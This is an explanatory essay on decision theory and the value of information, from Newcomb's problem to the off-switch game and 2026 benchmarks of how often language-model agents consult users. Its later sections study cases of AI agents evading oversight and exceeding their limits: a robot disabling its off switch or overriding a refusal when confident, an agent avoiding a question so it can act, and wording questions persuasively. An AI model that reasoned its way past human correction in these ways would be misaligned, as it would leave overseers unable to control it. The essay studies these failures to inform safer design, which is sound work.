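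Robert Nozick introduced the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both, so your choice now cannot change the contents.

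| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box alone | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both is better by 1,000 in either column, but people who take both nearly always find the closed box empty.

In evidential decision theory, the value of an act is the average of its outcomes, weighted by the probability of each state given that one does the act:

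Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | A) u(A, Hᵢ)

Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so that choice has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. An evidential chooser therefore takes only the closed box.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". In causal decision theory, the states are facts that the act can't influence, and the weights are their plain probabilities P(Hᵢ). If p is the probability that the closed box is full, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so a causal chooser takes both.

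### What the evidential chooser would pay

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Wells calls Viewcomb, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, you may look inside the closed box before you choose, or pay a fee to choose without looking.

An evidential chooser knows that once she has seen the contents, her choice will give her no further evidence about them. She will then take both boxes, because doing so gets her $1,000 more whatever she sees. But the predictor will probably have foreseen this, so she expects only $11,000 if she looks, compared with $990,000 if she chooses without looking. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look. (With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Wells puts the limit at $799,000.) A causal chooser takes both boxes whether or not he looks, so he gains nothing by looking and would pay nothing to avoid it.

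These figures assume that the predictor foresaw the effect of looking. In Skyrms's version, the experimenter warns people that her predictions are just as accurate for those offered a peek. If she had predicted only what people would do without looking, an evidential chooser who would have taken the closed box alone could look, almost certainly find the million, and take both boxes. That option is worth 991,000 to the chooser, who would therefore pay up to 1,000 for the look.

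Looking doesn't change the value of a dollar, so Good's premise of fixed utilities holds. But his premise that the choice to look doesn't bear on the state fails. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz works out the condition an evidential chooser would need instead. Each answer must have the same probability given that she looks as it has given that she takes a particular option without looking. Here, the probability of "full" is 0.01 if she looks and 0.99 if she takes only the closed box without looking. Good's formula uses only one probability for each answer. If she is nearly sure that she will take only the closed box without looking, the formula puts the value of looking at close to a million dollars, which is obviously wrong.

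The chooser can pay not to look and still follow expected-utility theory. Evidential decision theory fits Savage's framework if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" meet this condition until she looks. Once she has seen a full box, taking both boxes makes the prediction wrong and taking one makes it right. Good's proof can't use these states, because it needs states that are independent of her act both before and after she looks.

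Skyrms credits the discovery that Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory to a 1980 article by Adams and Rosenkrantz and to his own earlier work. By Ahmed and Salow's standard, an evidential chooser has no reason to look, because she would take both boxes whatever she saw.

### Rich people and rational people

Evidential choosers can point out that they end up richer, averaging $980,000 a round even after paying $10,000 not to look, while causal choosers average $11,000. Wells replies that this reflects the opportunities people get and not how well they use them. He imagines an observer who puts $1 million in the closed box for anyone with blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who leaves the $1,000 behind will usually be richer than a green-eyed person who takes both boxes, but he has still given up $1,000. Likewise, the predictor treats people generously if they look into Newcomb's box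 and then take it alone, even if it is empty. They do better than evidential choosers because they pay no fee, but Wells considers their behaviour insane.

He therefore constructs a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and there seems to be no reason to pay. A predictor, whom we can assume is infallible, has predicted which you will do and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and you will take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and you will pay. In the other two cases, a second fair coin decides whether the light is on. You may look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

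An evidential chooser who has seen the light would value her options as follows.

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

If the light is on, for example, paying is a sure sign that the box holds the cheque, while taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill. So she would pay $3,000 whatever she saw, and lose $2,000 on average. Knowing this, she pays $2,000 not to see the light and takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal chooser looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

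This is a better argument against the evidential chooser than the comparison of bank balances in Newcomb's problem, because the coin doesn't favour anybody. However, she would also gain $1,000 if she could look and then stick to her plan of taking the box for free. She pays to avoid a later choice that she expects to make and already disapproves of. In Newcomb's problem too, she would have no reason to pay if she could look and still take only the closed box.

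Richard Jeffrey, who developed the best-known form of evidential decision theory, hoped that such a chooser would change her mind as she deliberated. Once she was sure what she would do, doing it would no longer give her evidence about what was in the box, and she would see that taking both boxes was better. Skyrms doubts that this helps. Even if the final calculation favored taking both, she would first have to decide whether to make it. That is again a question about the value of information, so a chooser who refuses a free look into the box may also refuse to deliberate further.

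### Causal choosers who refuse

Skyrms extends Good's theorem to causal decision theory on two conditions. The answer must not affect the utility of any outcome or, within each state, the chance that an act will lead to a given outcome. Schwarz finds the argument hand-wavy and offers cases in which a causal chooser also turns down free information.

In one of them, you must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor predicted that you would look, she put $1 in the black box. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box. The other box is empty. You think both predictions equally likely, so the white box is worth $1 to you and the black box $0.50. If you don't look, you will take the white box. If you look, you will become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by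 your present probabilities. So you don't look. The weather has nothing to do with the money, but by looking you would also learn that you had looked, which is evidence about which box holds the money.

Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, had already shown that a causal chooser may refuse a free observation when observing is a symptomatic act. A symptomatic act is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause, and looking out of the window is one here. If such evidence might influence a later choice, the chooser may prefer at the start not to make that choice by causal decision theory. He may then refuse to observe because he knows he will make it that way. But Maher also proves that a causal chooser who can control his future choices never has reason to refuse a free observation. In the window case, he could look and still take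 the white box, which is worth the same $1 as not looking.

Control also matters in another of Schwarz's cases. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes, black or white, you would pick if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in it. A friend offers you a note saying where the money is, and you are 90% sure it is right. If you ignore the note and pick a box, you can expect $1. If you read it, you will follow it and expect $0.90. But suppose you have to settle your whole plan now, including which box to take if you ignore the note, and you have no idea which box the psychologist chose. Ignoring the note is then worth $0.50 whichever box you plan to take, while reading it is still worth $0.90. A causal chooser who can settle the whole plan in advance therefore reads the note, as Maher's result implies.

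Information can also hurt in games, where other people respond to what they know you know. *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, by Wheeler, describes a game devised by Martin Osborne. Two players are unsure which of two equally likely situations they are in. The second player has one move that is fairly good in both situations, and two others that are each very good in one and bad in the other. If neither player knows the situation, the second makes her safe move, the first cooperates, and each gets 2. If she learns the situation and he knows that she has, he expects her to exploit it, so he protects himself and her payoff drops to at most 1.5. She would have got 3 by learning it secretly, so the harm comes from his knowing that she knows. In Good's terms, his move is part of the state, so her decision to become informed affects the state.

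### Foreseeing a change of mind

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) objects to evidential decision theory because its followers can foresee that more information will reverse their preferences. His principle of Desire Reflection requires an option's present desirability to equal its expected future desirability. He relies only on Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids violations that arise merely from conditionalizing on evidence. To support it, he imagines a friend who shares your goals and initial opinions, has learned something more, and may tell you only what to do. He argues that you should surely take the friend's advice, and that your better-informed future self deserves the same trust. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who had seen inside the closed box would always advise you to take both boxes.

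An evidential chooser violates the principle because her weights depend on the act. Let the Iₖ be the things she might learn. The probability of an outcome O given act A is now

Σₖ P(Iₖ | A) P(O | A and Iₖ)

The average of the values that she expects this probability to have later is

Σₖ P(Iₖ) P(O | A and Iₖ)

The two sums can differ if the act is evidence about what she will learn. Suppose she is almost certain that she has taken the closed box alone, and she will see the contents later. Taking both is worth 11,000 to her now, but she expects to value it at about 991,000 on average after she sees the contents. A causal chooser uses P(Iₖ) throughout, so his values obey the principle as long as he learns only about how things stood before he acted and his states settle the chances of each outcome.

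In Arntzenius's example, Mary types her choice into a computer and sees the contents afterwards, when she no longer quite remembers what she typed. Schwarz replied in *Desire Reflection*, a 2008 blog post, with an ordinary lottery. A $1 ticket gives Mary an even chance of winning $1,000, and an administrative error gives her a chance of 0.0001 if she doesn't buy one. She should obviously buy it. Later she learns whether she has won, but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she won or lost, she would now be $1 better off if she hadn't bought one, so she hopes she didn't, and she violates the principle without having done anything wrong.

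Schwarz is right that Desire Reflection can't be a general requirement on what one hopes to have done. But Mary's later hope is harmless, because she can't learn the result until it is too late to act on it. An evidential chooser who looked into Newcomb's box before choosing would act on her reversed preference, which is why she pays not to look. Schwarz defends a different principle, that the desirability of an option, given that one will later assign it desirability x, is x. Mary satisfies this principle in the lottery, and it also holds for Newcomb's box, since taking both boxes when one will see a full box is worth 1,001,000 both before and after looking. A chooser can therefore obey the principle and still pay not to look.

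Ryan Carey, commenting on a 2016 post by Armstrong, wrote that conservation of expected ethics is roughly what Arntzenius calls Weak Desire Reflection. Both equate a present value with an average of expected later ones, but they concern different quantities, and an agent can satisfy either without the other.

The evidential chooser in Newcomb's problem is always certain of her utility function. She wants money and will go on wanting it, so nothing she does changes the probability that this is the correct function. She satisfies Armstrong's condition but violates Weak Desire Reflection.

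The agent that knows its programmer would say "cake" violates Armstrong's condition, but it satisfies Desire Reflection if we describe its options fully. It values causing three deaths at 0 if it has asked and at 1.5 if it hasn't, and neither value will foreseeably change. It violates Desire Reflection only if we describe both options as "cause three deaths", which would lose its value once the agent asked. The result depends on how we individuate outcomes, as it did for the traveller Maurice.

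Arntzenius's remark about changes of taste applies to this agent. A person who likes bananas today and knows he will like oranges tomorrow can still satisfy Desire Reflection, as long as he already wants an orange for tomorrow's lunch. Similarly, the agent already wants to bake cake if it is told "cake", though it prefers not to be told.

### When asking makes the difference

Adopting causal decision theory would stop some refusals to ask moral questions. Imagine a child for whom taking a cookie is worth −1 if its parents object and 1 if they don't, whether or not they have said so. It has noticed that children with strict parents tend to ask. Suppose the probability that its parents object is 0.9 given that it asks and 0.1 given that it doesn't. An evidential child values silent theft at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and asking first at 0.1, so it doesn't ask. A causal child reasons that asking can't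 make its parents strict, so it asks whenever it has any doubt that they approve. (An evidential child that knew its parents well would also ask, since its own habits would tell it nothing further about them.)

Armstrong's child is different, because asking can make the theft wrong by the child's standard. A causal chooser counts that as an effect of asking, so a child who reasons causally stays silent, just as one who reasons evidentially would. The agent that expects to hear "cake" would also refuse to ask under either decision theory, because its designers made correctness depend on whether anybody had spoken.

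Repairing the learning process while ignoring the decision theory wouldn't be enough either. The child that worries about having strict parents can discover the right answer but not change it, so its learning process seems to be uninfluenceable. But Armstrong and his colleagues assume that the probabilities of the possible worlds are the same whatever policy the agent adopts. An evidential chooser who treats its policy as a sign of which world it is in doesn't share that assumption, and may still refuse to ask.

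## A robot that can ask a human before it acts

A designer who wants a machine to consult people can try to build one for which all of Good's premises hold, so that it never expects to lose by asking. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) took roughly this approach in *The Off-Switch Game*. They studied a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that utility is. The person's preferences are a fixed fact, and the robot learns about them from what the person does.

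### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the person to approve it or switch the robot off.

| | Person approves | Person switches the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

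A rational person approves if U is positive and refuses if it is negative, so deferring is worth U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. This is Good's argument again, with "yes" and "no" as the possible observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. The gain over the better of the other options is the smaller of these two amounts:

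P(U > 0) × E(U | U > 0)

P(U < 0) × E(−U | U < 0)

Deferring beats switching off by the upper amount and acting at once by the lower one.

Neth takes an example from a book by Stuart Russell, who helped invent the game. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. That gives a 60% chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of 30 if she does, and a 40% chance that she would dislike it, with an average value of −20.

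| Plan | Alice would like it (0.6) | Alice would dislike it (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 30 | 0 | 18 |

Rob therefore asks. The gain of 8 over booking at once is 0.4 × 20, the loss that Alice's refusal would prevent.

Rob has this reason to ask only because it treats Alice's reply as evidence of what she wants. If it thought she would approve 60% of the time whatever the hotel was worth to her, deferring would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 it expects from booking, so it would book without asking. The compensated agent of Soares and colleagues is at best indifferent to its shutdown button, but Rob has a reason to keep its off switch working, since Alice will use it only to prevent what Rob would also want to prevent.

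### When Rob is sure of the answer

Suppose Rob is certain that the hotel would be worth −20 to Alice, and so expects her to say no. Asking and doing nothing are both worth 0, while booking is worth −20, so Rob gains nothing by asking and doesn't book. If Rob is instead certain that the hotel would be worth 30 to her, it can book without asking, and Alice would have agreed. In both cases Rob does what it would have done after hearing her answer.

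The agent that knew its programmer would say "cake" also had nothing to learn, but it killed three people because its designers had made the value of a death depend on whether the programmer had spoken. Rob's learning process is uninfluenceable: Alice would dislike the hotel just as much if nobody had asked her about it, so Rob can't make the booking any better by staying silent.

Certainty does make deference fragile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot is sure of U, deferring is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. They also consider a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and who approves the action with probability

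1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

When β is close to 0, Alice nearly always answers correctly, and when it is very large, she answers at random. If Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 10 to her and β is 5, she will approve with probability 0.88. Asking is then worth 8.8 and booking directly is worth 10, so Rob books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this reasonable in some cases. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it is clear what the car should do and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

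Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach a similar result when the person first tells the robot some of her preferences. In their example, she compares risotto recipes, and the robot learns from this how much butter she likes. She has no reason to lie, but she may confuse recipes that she likes about equally. Benavoli et al. conclude that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain of her utility.

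A machine that knows a person's preferences perfectly may still need to ask her about other things. Alice may know, for example, that the hotel is closed for repairs. In the original game, however, the only thing the robot doesn't know is what the action is worth to Alice.

### Doubts about one's own reasoning

Neth has two objections to the idea that uncertainty about our preferences will make machines defer to us. One is that a machine may not value learning, even if what it learns is true and it gives up nothing to learn it. Good's theorem applies only if an agent is certain it will conditionalize, and Neth thinks few agents should be certain of this.

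In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth gives the example of Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A bet on either side wins $1 or loses $2, so each bet has an expected value of −$0.50 and she would rather not bet. She can see the first toss for free before deciding. The first toss carries no information about the second, so seeing it should make no difference to her decision.

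However, Ann thinks there is some probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 0.9 sure that the second toss will differ from the first. Betting on that side would then seem to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70, so she would take the bet, which she now values at −$0.50. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 and not looking is worth 0. As an expected-utility maximiser, she must refuse to look if ε is above 0.

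Information that would help a perfect reasoner can also be worth refusing. In another version, the coin has an unknown bias, and after one toss Ann should be two-thirds confident that the next will land the same way. A small bet would then be worth $1/3 to her. But with probability ε she will overreact and make a reckless bet instead, which is worth −$2 by the opinion she ought to have. Looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is above 1/7. (Neth has her become exactly 0.9 confident when she overreacts, but the two bets would then look equally good, so she needs to be slightly more confident than that.)

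Ann may always update correctly, but she refuses to look because she isn't certain that she will. Neth argues that such certainty would be unreasonable, because how people will respond to evidence is an empirical question, and they could have a stroke or commit a well-known fallacy. Machines have a further reason for doubt, because exact conditionalization takes too much computation in many realistic problems. They will have to approximate it, and a sophisticated machine would presumably know this about itself.

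### Agents that weigh risk or lack exact probabilities

Designers may also want a machine that doesn't maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory in which people may give extra weight to the worst that could happen. In both her theory and expected-utility theory, an act's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus a weighted sum of the possible improvements on it. Expected-utility theory weights each improvement by the probability p of getting at least that much, while Buchak weights it by r(p), where r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², for example, an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement's utility.

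Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) show in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* how this can lead someone to avoid information. A person holds one of a hundred equally likely lottery tickets and must choose between two prize schemes.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe scheme | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky scheme | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The safe scheme is worth 1,000. With r(p) = p², the risky one is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so she chooses the safe one. Suppose she can find out whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky scheme offers a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which is worth about 1,653 to her, so she will switch to it. If it isn't, both schemes pay the same. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing the risky scheme, and she would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it.

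An expected-utility maximiser who cares only about money would have chosen the risky scheme from the start, because it is worth 1,090. Campbell-Moore and Salow also argue that a person with Buchak's attitude to risk may be right to avoid evidence even when she cares only about having accurate opinions. Designers therefore can't rely on the goal of having accurate opinions to make a risk-averse machine ask.

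Imprecise probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose an agent can take a bet that gains 3 if a fair coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. The bet's expected value is 1. The agent has no idea whether a stranger likes opera, so its probability for this covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Somebody offers to tell it whether "the coin landed heads" and "the stranger likes opera" are both true or both false. If so, heads is as likely as the stranger liking opera, and if not, as likely as the stranger disliking it. Either answer spreads the agent's probability of heads over the whole range, and the bet's expected value may then be anything from −1 to 3.

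An agent that judges each act by its lowest possible value will decline the bet after hearing either answer. It would therefore give up as much as 1 to avoid hearing the answer. A more permissive rule allows any act that is best under at least one probability in the range. Under this rule, the agent may bet or decline after hearing the answer, so it may avoid the answer but doesn't have to. Bradley and Steele prefer theories that permit agents to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to avoid it.

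Ann breaks no rule of expected-utility theory, while the other two agents follow different theories. But none of the three cases explains what the cookie child does. Each gives an agent a reason not to ask, as the trouble of asking or an unreliable adviser would, but doesn't make a wrong act look better. An agent that minds doing wrong and is certain that taking the cookie is wrong still won't take it.

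### Answers that may be wrong

Neth's other objection applies even to a machine that satisfies all of Good's premises. Suppose Rob is more confident than before, and thinks the hotel's value to Alice could be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it without asking is now worth 40. There is a 90% chance she would like it, and if she does, it is worth 45 on average. If she always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks, but gains only 0.5 by asking.

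Now suppose that Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. If Rob does whatever she seems to say, it books in two kinds of cases. With probability 0.9(1 − ε) she would like the hotel and approves, and with probability 0.1ε she would dislike it but approves by mistake. The value of deferring is

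0.9(1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 if ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Beyond that point, Rob does better to book without asking.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent can still choose any action after it learns the answer. A robot that defers must do as it is told. Suppose the error rate is 2% and Alice says no. There is still a 15.5% chance that she would like the hotel, so the expected value of booking it is 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8. If Rob were free to choose, it would book the hotel despite her refusal.

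| Error rate | Book without asking | Ask and obey | Ask, then choose freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 40 | 39.7 | 40 |

The numbers in the last column never fall below 40, as Good's theorem requires. At 2%, Rob has no reason to avoid her answer, but only because it would ignore a refusal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves allowed for a similar case, in which a robot that can get the same information from another source may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself.

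The threshold of 1.2% depends on two assumptions, one of which is how confident Rob is. With the original range of −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob would ask and obey as long as Alice was wrong less than about 31% of the time. Conversely, Neth notes that for any error rate above 0, we can make Rob confident enough to stop deferring.

The other assumption is that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a hotel she would love as about one she would barely notice. If she mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake, as in the formula above, they do less harm. With β = 3, she would answer wrongly about 4% of the time, but deferring would still be worth about 40.4, and Rob would ask.

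### Should a robot obey an unreliable answer?

One could reply that Rob is right not to defer, because an answer that is often wrong deserves less weight. The car shouldn't obey the toddler, for example. *The Veto Variable* cites a 2017 study by Smitha Milli and others, which found that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders.

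Neth accepts that Rob's decision is rational given its prior probabilities, but points out that these may be badly wrong. Suppose Alice hates expensive hotels, and the designers have mistakenly given Rob the confident range of −10 to 90. She says no, and Rob concludes that her answer was probably worth ignoring, for the reasons just given. The off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to describe people's preferences correctly, since the machine would defer to people who knew them. If answers can be misleading, the designers have to get the machine's prior right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier.

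Neth also considers another of Russell's examples, a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that we would approve, and suspects we might answer wrongly, it may go ahead without asking. He doubts such failures would be rare, since people often misreport what they want, and he warns that a single failure could be irreversible.

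Neth has shown that the original guarantee fails, but the calculations are still useful to designers. A machine that starts out very unsure what we want will tolerate many more wrong answers before it stops deferring than one that starts out nearly certain. The risk is greatest with a machine that has observed people for a long time and become confident in the wrong conclusion about what they want.

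### When asking changes what the person wants

Neth sets aside the possibility that Rob's proposal changes Alice's preferences. If it did, learning would not be free in Good's sense, which requires that utilities stay unchanged. We can easily work out the consequences in the hotel example with the original range of −40 to 60.

Suppose that asking reminds Alice of the price and makes the hotel worth 20 less to her. After Rob asks, the hotel could be worth anything from −60 to 40. She would approve with probability 0.4, and the hotel would then be worth 20 on average, so asking is worth 8. Booking without asking is still worth 10, so Rob books without asking, even though Alice is perfectly rational and always tells the truth. If a well-worded question instead made the hotel worth 20 more to her, asking would be worth 32, and Rob would have a reason to word his questions persuasively.

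Rob's position is now close to that of the cookie child, because asking changes what the act is worth. The designers could tell Rob to satisfy the preferences Alice had before it asked. Rob doesn't know these preferences, but asking can't change them. Her answer, however, is no longer an accurate guide to them. If the question has put her off by 20, she will approve only if the hotel was originally worth more than 20 to her. The probability of this is 0.4, and the hotel is then worth 40 on average, so asking is worth 16 and Rob once more chooses to ask. But the designers would have to decide that Alice's earlier preferences are the ones that count, even if the question had simply made her think.

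### Games between an agent and an overseer

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cases in which each side knows something the other doesn't. It finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid being switched off if it has information that she lacks. Letting the two communicate never lowers the payoff they can expect, but limited communication can make the machine defer less often.

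In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent chooses at each step between acting on its own and asking, while a person chooses between trusting and overseeing it. The person can correct the agent only if it asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, whenever the agent gains nothing by asking rather than acting on its own, the person gains nothing from its asking either. One way to meet the conditions is to give both the same reward, and the result then follows almost immediately.

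One of the conditions, the ask-burden assumption, rules out people who benefit directly from being asked more often, such as a parent who wants a child to ask permission as a matter of respect. If the parent's authority matters in its own right, as it does when the parent's answers are commands, the child may gain by not asking while the parent loses.

Overman and Bayati tested the idea on a grid. They trained a policy to find a route, fixed it, added patches of lava, and then trained a second layer to learn when to ask for help. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the two players' interventions fell from about half the time to 28.2%. They then trained two language models, one as the agent and one playing the human, on 144 tasks involving tools such as email and payment services. In one task, the user asks the agent to place a trade but doesn't say how much to buy or sell. They report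 that training reduced safety violations, but they haven't yet tested the method with real people. In both experiments the designers had already specified which actions were harmful, so the agents learned when to seek correction, not what people value.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes a warehouse robot that doesn't consult its operator because it expects her to give permission. The robot is about to quickly grasp an item on a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see. To her, the grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so the grasp's expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking would subtract 100 from the value and wouldn't change her decision,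 so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf will probably collapse.

The robot goes ahead with a grasp it knows to be dangerous because the game lets it only act or ask, and it can't stop by itself. The failure disappears if the operator knows that the robot asks only when something is wrong, because she then learns of the fault from the question and stops the grasp. A question can therefore be useful for what the person learns from it, as well as for the answer the robot gets.

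### How often language models ask

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how often language-model agents consult their users, and the results vary widely between models. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave agents software and database tasks and a tool for asking a human. GPT 5.3 Codex asked 1.5 questions per software task and 1.0 per database task, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 and 4.5. But across both kinds of task, most of Claude Opus 4.6's questions didn't address a real gap in its instructions (40% precision), and it never asked about roughly half of the gaps (49% recall).

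*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks that involved finding information, users often left out some of their requirements, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

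On tasks that involved taking action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review things first, and in 16% when the user told them to act. About 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. The average score was 0.14 in cases with such an answer and 0.29 in the others.

An agent can succeed without asking a question it should have asked. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed runs in which an agent had ended up with the right item on a website, and checked whether it had known which item the user meant. Of the 44 successful runs by two of the models, Terra and Gemini, 38 involved a choice between items that the agent could not tell apart at the time, so those successes look like lucky guesses. The agent got an answer from the user before choosing in only two of the 44 runs.

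An agent's failure to ask does not by itself show that it expected an unwelcome answer. It may not have noticed that the request was ambiguous, or its training may have rewarded it for finishing without interrupting anyone. It may have expected the user to say yes, as the warehouse robot did, or judged that the answer wouldn't be worth the delay. These benchmarks mostly concern missing details, such as which item a user wants, and an agent has no obvious reason to prefer one answer to another in those cases.

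To find the kind of silence Armstrong described, researchers would need pairs of tasks that differ only in the answer the agent expects, and an independent way to check what it expects. An agent like the one on the grid with two parents would ask when the answer might suit it. When it was sure the answer wouldn't, it would stay silent and do what it expected to be told not to do. Rob would also stay silent if it was sure Alice would say no, but it wouldn't book the hotel.
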